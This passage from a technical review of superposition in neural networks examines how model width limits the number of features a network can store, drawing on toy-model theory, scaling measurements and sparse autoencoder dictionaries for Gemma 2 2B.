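Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. After training, the length of $w_i$ shows whether the network represents the feature. A length near zero means that the network has dropped it.

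In one experiment, a network had five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before it. Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features and ignored the other fifteen, no matter how sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always active, but began to store more than five as they became sparser. The less important features shared dimensions first, usually as antipodal pairs, in which one direction is the negative of the other. The most important features had dedicated dimensions for longest. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

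The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it has dropped, and when the network has stored a feature, a negative bias removes small positive readings caused by interference.

### Why sparse features share dimensions

In the one-dimensional example from Shi and colleagues, two yes-or-no features share an axis, and the ReLU readout fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each failure makes both readings wrong, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. A network that instead stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an error of $p$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below ½. Outputting the dropped feature's average value instead of zero lowers the error to $p(1-p)$ and moves the threshold to ⅓. At $p = 0.01$, sharing still cuts the error by a factor of about 50.

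Guo, Liu and Gore make a similar argument for wider networks in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They start with $d$ features on perpendicular directions and add one more, opposite an existing feature. The benefit is proportional to $p$, the probability that a feature is active, and the harm is proportional to $p^2$. In their main setting, $p$ is 0.5%, so the benefit is about 200 times the harm. When sparse, independent features outnumber dimensions, a network with no overlap is therefore never optimal. This is as true at a width of 16,384 as at 2,304, so superposition in Gemma 2 2B would not by itself show that its stream is unusually short of dimensions.

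Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, treat dimensions as a budget that the network divides among its features. They define the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has ½, and each of three directions spread evenly around a plane has ⅔. The capacities of all the features add up to at most $d$. If Gemma 2 2B stored a million features with equal capacity, each would get about 0.0023 of a dimension. Capacity measures only a feature's geometric share of the dimensions, not how accurately the model can read the feature.

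In Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, which has a quadratic objective, the most important features get whole dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions. Sharing requires features with a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so it meets this requirement when it is active less than a third of the time.

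### The critical width

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but left open how many it would store at a given width. To find out, Guo and colleagues gave the toy model 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 on average were active at once, with strengths between 0 and 2. They trained networks of many widths on this data. A wider network also has more parameters, since the model is little more than an $n \times d$ matrix, but the number of useful features and the average number active stay fixed.

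Narrow networks represent some features well and drop the rest, although they could have represented all of them weakly. The represented features have directions with a length of around 1, and the dropped features have directions with almost no length. All 10,000 features are statistically interchangeable, so nothing in the data favours one over another. Wider networks drop fewer features, and at the critical width they drop none.

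To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^4},$$

which equals the number of represented features if they all have the same length and the others have none. At every width they tested, $r/d$ was above 1, so there was always superposition. It peaked near the critical width. They plot fully represented networks from a width of 350 upward, where 10,000 features amount to about 29 per dimension. At a width of 1,000 there are 10 per dimension. Narrowing the network from 1,000 to 350 therefore packs the features more tightly. Well below the critical width, the network stores fewer features and also fewer per dimension.

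In the narrowest networks, the error comes mainly from dropped features and depends only weakly on width. Once every feature has a direction, the error comes from interference and is roughly inversely proportional to width, as Liu, Liu and Gore predicted in 2025.

Training also improves the arrangement, though only slightly when features greatly outnumber dimensions. In a variant that forces all directions to have the same length, the mean squared overlap reached the Welch bound, the lowest value any arrangement can achieve. The trained networks made large positive interference rarer than it would be under a bell curve, which helps because the ReLU already removes negative interference. This effect faded as the number of features per dimension grew.

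### The costs that set the critical width

Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of storing it. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p = k/n$, and its strength when active has mean $\bar v$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$. If the network drops the feature, it misses nearly all of this signal, at a cost of about

$$p\,(\bar v^2 + \sigma_v^2).$$

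The width doesn't appear in this expression. It does affect the cost of storing the feature, which arises in three steps.

1. The other active features interfere with the reading. The noise has variance $(k/d)(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)$, which is the square of the $\sqrt{k/d}$ noise for random directions, scaled by the typical strength.
2. The network has to suppress this noise for absent features, which outnumber active ones by about 200 to 1 in the main experiment. It does so with a negative bias of about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$ standard deviations of the noise, or 3.3 in this case.
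3. The same bias lowers the readings of features that are present. Longer directions amplify all readings and partly make up for this, but no single length can correct both strong and weak activations.

When active features are few compared with the width, the third step accounts for most of the cost, which comes to about

$$p \cdot 2\sigma_v^2\,\frac{k}{d}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

This falls as the network gets wider. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, it equals the cost of dropping the feature when $d = \tfrac12 k\ln(n/k)$. But one more stored feature also adds noise to the readings of all the others, which doubles the effective cost. The critical width is therefore

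$$d^* \approx \frac{4\sigma_v^2}{\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2}\;k\ln\frac{n}{k},$$

and the fraction in front equals 1 for those strengths. With 50 of 10,000 features active, the formula gives 265. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of active features and divided each width by $k\ln(n/k)$, the transitions lined up, which supports this part of the formula.

The fraction at the front of the short formula is less reliable. It falls to zero when all active features have the same strength, which would mean that even a very narrow network could represent every feature. In the trained networks, however, more uniform strengths raised the critical width. A fuller numerical version of the theory does predict an increase.

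The expression $k\ln(n/k)$ also describes how many dimensions a search for the sparsest explanation needs. But compressed sensing concerns which features a good decoder could recover, while the critical width concerns which features are worth storing for a network that reads them in one step.

### A million features in 2,304 dimensions

If a million features would be useful to Gemma 2 2B and 100 are active at a token, the formula gives a critical width of $100\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 920, so the model's 2,304 dimensions would be enough for all of them. With 400 active, the critical width is $400\ln(2{,}500)$, or about 3,130, and the model would have to drop some features.

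The theory predicts that a network whose width $d$ is below the critical width $d^*$ stores a fraction $d/d^*$ of the features. In the table, the number of useful features is fixed at a million, and only the width and the number of active features vary. The first row describes a hypothetical model half as wide as Gemma 2 2B.

| Width $d$ | Stored, 100 active | Per dimension | Stored, 400 active | Per dimension |
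|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 1,000,000 | 868 | 368,000 | 320 |
| 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 434 | 736,000 | 320 |
| 7,168 | 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,000,000 | 140 |
| 16,384 | 1,000,000 | 61 | 1,000,000 | 61 |

Halving the width from 2,304 doubles the number of features per dimension (the density) when 100 features are active, but when 400 are active, the density stays at 320 and the network stores half as many features. The theory limits density to $n/(k\ln(n/k))$ for these strengths, which depends on the data and not on the width. In the experiments, density fell somewhat at widths below the critical width, because the constant limit assumes much sparser features than Guo and colleagues could test.

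A narrow stream may hold fewer features without holding more per dimension. A low feature count per dimension could even indicate scarce width. If Gemma 2 2B has dropped a concept that a wider model represents, its stream has no direction for that concept, and an SAE of any size would fail to find it.

The critical width depends much more on the number of active features than on the number of useful ones. With 100 features active, ten times as many useful features would raise the critical width only from 920 to about 1,150. For a million useful features, the limit is about 280 active features in a stream of 2,304 dimensions, 1,040 in one of 7,168 and 2,780 in one of 16,384. A wider model that recognises more properties of each token would use some of this extra capacity.

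These figures are illustrative because the constant factor for a language model is unknown. If the constant were 3 rather than 1, Gemma 2 2B would have to drop features even with 100 active. If it were ½, the model could keep a million features with 400 active.

### Uneven and correlated features

Real features differ in importance and frequency, and weighing each feature's benefit against the error it adds suggests that a network will drop unimportant or rare ones first. An unimportant feature contributes little to the score when the network reads it correctly, but interferes with other features as much as an important one does. A rare feature helps only when it is active. Because it is absent nearly all the time, it needs a more negative bias, which makes the network read it less accurately when it does appear.

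Guo and colleagues studied uneven frequencies by making the probability of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 10,000 features, the most common feature was about five times as frequent as the average. As $\alpha$ increased from zero, the critical width rose because the network added the rarest features last. The overall error fell because the common features took up a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference.

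The transition remained distinct up to an exponent of about 1. At 2, the lengths of the directions decreased gradually from common features to rare ones, with no gap between stored and dropped features. Shi and colleagues report that measured token frequencies have an exponent near 1. If features are distributed like tokens, a language model may have no sharp critical width, and its rarer features may fade out gradually.

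The number of active features also varies from token to token. When Guo and colleagues increased this variation while keeping the average at 20, the critical width rose. The theory predicts this, because noise is worst on inputs with many active features.

Networks can also merge features. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath calculated the best solutions for two features in one dimension without a bias. When both features are important and often active, one solution gives them the same direction with equal weights, which makes them indistinguishable within the network. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated features took on positively aligned directions and helped to reconstruct each other. Guo and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where all features are always active together, a single direction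 is enough to record that they are on. The critical-width formula assumes independent features and doesn't cover merging. A researcher might easily mistake a merged feature for a dropped or polysemantic one.

### Reading what the network has stored

Storing a feature is useful only if later layers can read it. The toy model minimises average error, so a combination of features that causes a bad reading matters only as often as it occurs. For a linear readout that must work for every combination of $k$ active features, the sufficient width is the much larger one already given, proportional to $k^2\ln n$. The lower bound that Garg and colleagues prove is close to it: the width must grow at least as fast as

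$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

Doubling the number of active features quadruples the width known to be enough for a linear readout. For sparse optimisation, the sufficient width scales as $k\ln(n/k)$, so it slightly less than doubles.

The proof of the lower bound shows why separate probe directions don't remove the problem. Garg and colleagues make a table of how strongly each feature's probe responds to every feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed $d$. A theorem of Noga Alon (2003) implies that such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if the width is too small. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some probe responds noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least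 $k$ of these responses have the same sign, so if those $k$ features are active together, their effects add up and exceed the allowed error.

For a million features and an error limit just below ½, the bound's conditions hold only up to about 36 active features. The bound also doesn't apply to a decoder that takes several nonlinear steps. A stream of 2,304 dimensions could therefore store every useful feature in the toy model's sense and still contain combinations that a one-step readout decodes incorrectly.

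Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example of how this affects SAEs. Three features share a plane at 120-degree angles and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The ReLU readout gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two active features. They prove that this readout is an optimal solution for a simplified SAE when the directions form such regular shapes. They guarantee full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity. A feature with no matching latent may therefore still be present in the stream. Vompa proposes an SAE that refines its estimates over several steps to recover features that a linear readout cannot recover.

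### Computing with overlapping features

A language model also has to compute new features from stored ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network with fewer hidden neurons than features learned to output the absolute value of each feature. Several neurons contributed to each output, and inhibitory connections turned some of the unwanted positive interference negative so that the final ReLU could remove it.

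Shi and colleagues describe a network, constructed by Hänni and colleagues (2024), that computes the AND of every pair of features. Each neuron takes inputs from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two of them are active. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both features. Other active pairs can activate some of the same neurons, but this interference mostly averages out if few features are active.

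For $n$ overlapping input features and fixed $k$, the required number of neurons grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. This asymptotic result omits factors that can be very large. In the simpler case where every input has its own axis, Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor $(\log_2 n)^8$ alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

Repeated computation is harder because errors build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with layers that clean up the interference. With $m$ neurons per layer and a fixed limit on the number of active features, this design can imitate a sparse logical circuit with $m^{1.5}$ features per layer, up to logarithmic factors. They sketch a proof of this result, but their larger estimate of about $m^2$ computable features is informal.

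Adler and Shavit (2024) reach a near-quadratic limit by counting parameters. Suppose that one architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of $N$ pairwise ANDs, in any order, depending on how its weights are set. Specifying the list takes about $N\log N$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, $m$ neurons in each and limited precision per weight has only about $m^2$ bits to hold that information. The number of outputs can therefore be at most about

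$$N \approx \frac{m^2}{\log m}.$$

Their own design comes close to this limit, needing about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons when at most two features are active. Borobia and colleagues describe it as thresholding the values after each stage. Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs network can beat this rate because its list of outputs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to specify it.

If the number of features in a model followed a near-quadratic limit, wider models would have more features per dimension. The table below shows the increase relative to a width of 2,304, assuming the neuron count rises in proportion to stream width.

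| Features grow as | Total at 7,168 | Per dimension | Total at 16,384 | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 3.1× | 1.0× | 7.1× | 1.0× |
| $d^{1.5}$ | 5.5× | 1.8× | 19× | 2.7× |
| $d^2/\ln d$ | 8.4× | 2.7× | 40× | 5.7× |

The first row corresponds to the toy model below its critical width, where the theory predicts a constant density. In the other two rows, the wider model is more crowded by this measure, even though its directions can be closer to perpendicular.

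Both bounds concern neurons and specified logical tasks, not the residual stream of a trained language model. Each MLP in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 hidden neurons, four times the width of the stream. (The Gemma Team's report gives a feed-forward dimension of 18,432 because it counts two sets of 9,216 values, which the MLP multiplies pair by pair.) Adler and Shavit's argument also depends more on the number of parameters than on width, so a model with many more parameters could compute more features even if its stream were no wider. Kimi K3 differs from Gemma 2 2B far more in parameters than in width.

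It is also uncertain whether training would find such efficient designs. Shi and colleagues review three studies of a network with 50 neurons that must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that this network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to unintended mixing of features in the target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

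Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task with different loss functions. With squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to higher powers, from 2.5 to 8, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. In the fourth-power solution, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The width, inputs and number of features stayed the same, so the loss alone determined whether the network shared its neurons or dropped half of its features. Language models train on another loss, based on the probability they give to the next token, and Guo and colleagues have not yet tested whether the critical width carries over to it.

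## What do measurements on trained models of different widths show?

Token vectors tend to overlap less in wider language models, and larger models tend to represent a given feature with fewer neurons. But parameter count rose with width in these comparisons, as depth usually did, and no published study seems to separate their effects. Each measurement also uses token vectors, SAE latents or single neurons as a proxy for the model's features.

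### Controlling superposition in a toy model

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how a model's loss (its average error) depends on its width when features overlap. They began with the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues. In one set of runs, they gave the same 1,000 features to networks with widths from 10 to 100, and in another, the same 10,240 features to networks with widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 2.

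To change how many features a network stored, they changed its weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks all weights a little at each step. Their version adds the following change to every feature direction $w_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ sets the decay:

$$\Delta w_i = \begin{cases} -\eta\gamma\, w_i & \text{if } \gamma \geq 0,\\[4pt] \eta\lvert\gamma\rvert\, w_i\left(\dfrac{1}{\lVert w_i\rVert}-1\right) & \text{if } \gamma < 0. \end{cases}$$

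A positive $\gamma$ pulls all directions toward zero length, so only the features that reduce the loss most keep a direction. A negative $\gamma$ pulls all directions toward a length of 1, so even rare features keep one.

Networks trained with strong weight decay stored about as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest, while those trained with weak or negative decay stored all of them. For 1,000 features and a width of 100, weakening the decay therefore raises the number of stored features per dimension from about 1 to 10, with the same data and number of parameters. Two language models with 2,304-dimensional residual streams could likewise differ in superposition just because their developers trained them differently.

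The critical-width formula of Guo and colleagues helps explain why the strongly superposed networks of Liu and colleagues could store every feature. With one active feature, the formula gives a critical width of about 7 for 1,000 features and 9 for 10,240, which is below nearly every width that Liu and colleagues tried. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes equally frequent features. A language model whose residual stream is too narrow for its useful features might behave differently.

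### How the toy model's loss depends on width

Without superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network drops. It is approximately

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is active and 4/3 is the mean squared strength of an active feature. How fast this falls with width depends on how common the dropped features are. If the $i$-th most common feature has a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha = 1$ it falls very slowly. With a million such features, doubling the width from 2,304 to 4,608 would reduce the loss by only 11%.

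Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from interference. If only feature $j$ is active, the reading of feature $i$ is off by about $w_i \cdot w_j$. The square of this error averages about $1/d$ when the directions are evenly spread, so doubling the width $d$ halves the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of their larger set of networks with $L \propto d^{-a}$ and found $a$ was 1.01 for feature frequencies that fell exponentially, 1.0 for a power law with $\alpha = 1.2$, and 0.89 for frequencies that fell linearly. The loss fell clearly faster only for steep power laws, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

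They also raised the average number of active features from 1 to about 7.5. The loss rose roughly in proportion, and the exponent $a$ did not change, so the loss in this range depended on $k/d$, as the noise variance does for random directions.

### Half the square of the width

In the strongly superposed networks, the lengths of the feature directions fell into two groups, one above 1 and one below. The longer directions mostly belonged to frequent features, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. The number of longer directions was around $d^2/2$, or the total number of features if that was smaller.

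These directions were also more evenly spread than random ones. Their squared overlaps had the same average, $1/d$, but usually varied less from pair to pair. In an equiangular tight frame, the ideal version of such an arrangement, every pair overlaps by the same amount. A $d$-dimensional space can hold at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions arranged this way, which may be why the count was near $d^2/2$.

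| Width $d$ | Strongly represented features, $d^2/2$ | Per dimension, $d/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 2.7 million | 1,152 |
| 7,168 | 25.7 million | 3,584 |
| 16,384 | 134 million | 8,192 |

If the rule held for language models, a stream 7.1 times as wide as Gemma 2 2B's would have 7.1 times as many strongly represented features per dimension, but the typical overlap between those features would fall from 0.021 to 0.008.

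Applying this rule to Gemma 2 2B requires a long extrapolation, however. With 10,240 features, $d^2/2$ exceeds the number of available features from a width of 144 upward, so only the networks of width 128 or less test the rule, and Gemma 2 2B's stream is 18 times wider than 128. Also, $d^2/2$ is not a limit on storage. The networks still stored the features with shorter directions, and the researchers had chosen the total. Features per dimension fell as the networks got wider if we count all stored features, but rose until the networks ran out of features if we count only the strongly represented ones.

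### Token vectors in four families of language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, whose models range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model's output matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each row with the final state of the residual stream, and the larger the result, the higher the probability it gives that token. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction.

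Every row had a length well above zero, and the tokens far outnumbered the dimensions, so they concluded that all of these models are in strong superposition. They then scaled the rows to length 1 and found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/d$ as the models got wider, though they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

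$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0.$$

The fit used the same $C$ and $a$ for all models and texts, but a separate offset $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. $L_0$ is the loss that a larger model can't remove, such as loss from the unpredictability of the text itself. The best fit of these 18 parameters had $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$.

The case for superposition depends on comparing this exponent with the toy model's. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ near 1. At that value, the loss of a toy network without superposition would barely fall with width, while that of a strongly superposed one would fall as $1/d$. The language models were much closer to the strongly superposed case. To connect the toy model's squared error with the loss that language models use, Liu and colleagues analyzed a case where the final state points exactly along the correct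 token's row. The part of the loss that depends on width was again proportional to the squared overlaps.

### Other explanations for the 1/d trend

The overlap measurement is weak evidence about training, because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of $1/d$. The Welch bound prevents the mean from being much lower. For 50,000 tokens in 8,192 dimensions, it can be at most about 16% below $1/d$. Rows could overlap much more than random vectors, but in most of these models they apparently don't.

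Gemma 2 2B, which was not in the sample, probably departs from the trend. Its output matrix is also its embedding table, and Guha's score of 0.351 for that table requires a mean squared overlap of at least about 57 times $1/d$. A component shared by all rows could cause this overlap, so the score isn't good evidence of crowding either. But we can't assume that the $1/d$ pattern holds for this model.

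Treating tokens as features also means that the number of "features" can't grow with the model, because a model family normally keeps about the same vocabulary at every size. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 65 tokens per dimension at a width of 768 and only 6 at 8,192. The measurement therefore can't show whether wider models represent more properties of the text. If tokens were the features, the loss due to width would also vanish once the width reached the size of the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language may contain more independent things than a vocabulary has tokens, in which case the trend would continue past that width.

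The output matrix is also a poor guide to the features in the residual stream at middle layers, because it only has to separate possible next tokens. A state in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B may contain features for syntax, topic or earlier words that later layers use but that have no row in the output matrix. Liu and colleagues did not measure overlaps between such features.

Their loss fit has a different weakness, which is that it cannot separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. In the four families, parameter count grows roughly as $d^{2.5}$, so a loss that falls as $d^{-0.91}$ also falls as the parameter count to the power −0.36. Liu and colleagues give a second estimate, $a = 0.88 \pm 0.06$, from the Chinchilla models, a family that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling. They obtained it by multiplying the known exponent for parameter count, 0.35, by 2.52, the exponent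 that relates parameter count to width. The second estimate therefore agrees with the first but does not test width separately.

Depth also grows with width. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss has one part due to width and another due to depth, and that good designs balance the two. An exponent near 1 could then appear in the total loss even if there were a reason for it in only one part. They also cite a toy model by Song and colleagues that predicts a $1/d$ loss without superposition, because many parameters do the same job and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues consider this model less relevant to language models because it assumes more parameters than the task needs.

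Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements on the output matrix don't show what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics. Without that test, the results are consistent with narrow models losing accuracy to interference, but don't establish it.

### Effective features in SAE activations

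Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure of superposition that doesn't need a list of features. They run an SAE on many inputs and add up each latent's activation. Dividing by the total for all latents gives each latent's share, $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

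If four latents have equal shares, $F$ is 4, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2, so the measure gives little weight to latents that are rare or weak. Dividing $F$ by the width gives an estimate of features per dimension, and Bereska and colleagues count a ratio above 1 as superposition.

They checked the method on 100 toy networks that represented 20 features in 5 dimensions. The SAE estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

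They measured only one pretrained language model, Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each of its six layers. The number of effective features was highest for MLP outputs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for attention outputs. The largest value was for the MLP in layer 1, but the paper gives it as 10,000 in a caption and 5,600 in the text, which is about 20 or 11 features per dimension. We can't determine the effect of width from a single language model. However, the values vary between layers even though every vector has 512 dimensions and every SAE has the same number of latents, so something other than width must have a large influence on $F$.

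Bereska and colleagues varied the width of the residual stream in very small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences of up to five symbols. They compiled some of these models from programs directly into transformer weights and trained others from scratch. They then used a learned projection to compress the stream into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal model started with 45 dimensions and about 12 effective features, or 0.3 per dimension. As the stream narrowed, the ratio rose to 1 but no higher. Further narrowing removed features, and eventually the model failed at its task. The sorting model followed the same pattern with about 10 features.

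This is a cleaner test of width than any comparison between language models, because the task stayed the same. But the tasks probably need nearly all of their features on every input, and superposition depends on features being inactive most of the time. The result agrees with the toy models for dense features. Language has many rare features, so it should allow more superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, tended to reduce the number of effective features in narrow image classifiers and increase it in wide ones. The wider layers also had more parameters and were given larger SAEs, so width may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern resembles that of toy networks, which either drop features or store more of them.

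The estimate depends on the SAE as well as the model. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons, varying the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a moderate penalty on activations, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept growing, apparently because the SAE split single features into finer ones, and with a very strong penalty the features disappeared. They did not repeat this test on Pythia-70M, so we don't know whether a larger dictionary would have given a higher $F$ there.

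For these reasons they recommend using $F$ only to compare networks measured with the same SAE settings. For models of different widths, "the same" could mean the same dictionary size $M$ or the same expansion ratio $M/d$. If researchers keep $M$ fixed, the wider model has a lower maximum number of features per dimension, because $F$ can't exceed $M$. If they keep $M/d$ fixed, the wider model gets more latents, which could raise $F$ even if the model has no more features.

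### Neurons in Pythia models of different sizes

In the earliest of these comparisons across model sizes, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to detect more than 100 features, such as the programming language of a file or the occupation of a person, from the activations of MLP neurons. They limited each classifier to a set number of neurons, from 256 down to one. If a classifier using one neuron works nearly as well as one using 256, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that feature.

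Larger models needed fewer neurons on average to represent a feature, but the trend differed greatly between features. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in the larger models, while those of parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some very simple features of the text, the smallest models had the most concentrated representation.

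Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes behind this mixture. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neuron only above a certain model size. Larger models may also replace one general neuron with several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A classifier for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron has a clearer meaning, so needing several neurons doesn't prove superposition.

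The best examples of superposition found in the seven models were in the early layers. No single neuron reliably identified the phrase "social security", because each one also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. Token pairs are well suited to superposition because there are billions of possible pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron at any practical width, and only one pair can end at any given position. In all seven models, the early layers had unusually large input weights combined with negative biases, as the toy theory predicts for neurons that handle many features.

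The largest of these models has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest has about 12,000. Switching off one neuron for French increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. All seven models learned from the same dataset, but width, depth and parameter count increased together, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of width either.

It also concerns MLP neurons rather than the residual stream. A feature with its own neuron in the MLP may still have to share dimensions with other features once the MLP writes it to the stream.

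Later researchers studied SAE latents, which don't have to line up with neurons and so can also describe the residual stream. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of latents that respond to a single token falls by about two-thirds with each tenfold increase in parameters. Latents for parts of words and for concepts become rarer more slowly, and the share of polysemantic latents stays about constant. On this evidence, larger models don't have cleaner latents overall, which is less encouraging than the average trend for neurons. However, the shares also depend on the size of the dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, single-token latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48% of the dictionary when it grew from 4 to 32 times the model's width.

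### Comparisons within the Gemma 2 family

No published study seems to count the features that smaller and larger models of one family represent, but two studies of Gemma 2 contain looser observations. *SAIF* (2025) uses SAEs to find latents that respond to instructions, such as a request for a French translation. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents gave almost no interpretable ones there, while one of about 65,000 worked well. For Gemma 2 9B, even the smallest dictionary was enough. This may be because features are harder to separate in the 2B model's narrower stream. It could equally be because the 9B model, with three and a half times the parameters, represents instructions more clearly, and the comparison is qualitative. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a system that writes descriptions of latents and reports larger differences between layers in Gemma 2 27B than in the 9B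 model. It suggests, as a hypothesis for future work, that larger models divide concepts at a different level of detail.

Even reliable feature counts for the Gemma 2 models would not show how width affects the number of features. From the 2B to the 27B model, the width doubles and the number of parameters rises tenfold, so either could explain a larger count. A better test would compare models with the same training data and about the same number of parameters but different widths, which would require making the wider models shallower.

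## How large must a dictionary be, and does feature splitting depend on model width?

Until researchers train such models, the most detailed lists of possible features in Gemma 2 2B come from SAEs. The main public collection for this model has dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, or 7 to 455 for each of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions. The right size depends on how many features the model represents, how often each one occurs, and how much error a researcher will accept, so width alone doesn't determine it. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, can happen even when all of the model's features are perpendicular.

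### The Gemma Scope dictionaries

Gemma Scope, a collection by Lieberum and colleagues, has seven dictionary sizes for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, each twice the one before. The last two columns of the table show how many latents would give the same expansion ratio, $M/d$, in wider models.

| Dictionary size $M$ | Layers covered | Training tokens | Ratio $M/d$ | Same ratio at $d$ = 7,168 | Same ratio at $d$ = 16,384 |
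|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | all 26 | 4 billion | 7 | 51,000 | 117,000 |
| 32,768 | 12 | 8 billion | 14 | 102,000 | 233,000 |
| 65,536 | all 26 | 8 billion | 28 | 204,000 | 466,000 |
| 131,072 | 12 | 8 billion | 57 | 408,000 | 932,000 |
| 262,144 | 12 | 8 billion | 114 | 816,000 | 1.9 million |
| 524,288 | 12 | 8 billion | 228 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| 1,048,576 | 5, 12 and 19 | 16 billion | 455 | 3.3 million | 7.5 million |

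Only two of the dictionary sizes are available for every layer. At layer 12, Lieberum and colleagues trained the sizes up to 524,288 with matching sparsity penalties so that others could study the effect of dictionary size.

For each size and layer, the collection includes several SAEs with different values of L0. The versions that researchers treat as canonical have an L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Because the firing rates of all latents add up to L0, the average latent fires less often in a larger dictionary unless L0 rises with dictionary size. At an L0 of 100, the average latent fires once in 164 tokens in the smallest dictionary and once in about 10,500 in the largest. Lieberum and colleagues saw this shift in Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 50, although a small cluster of latents fired very often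 at every dictionary size.

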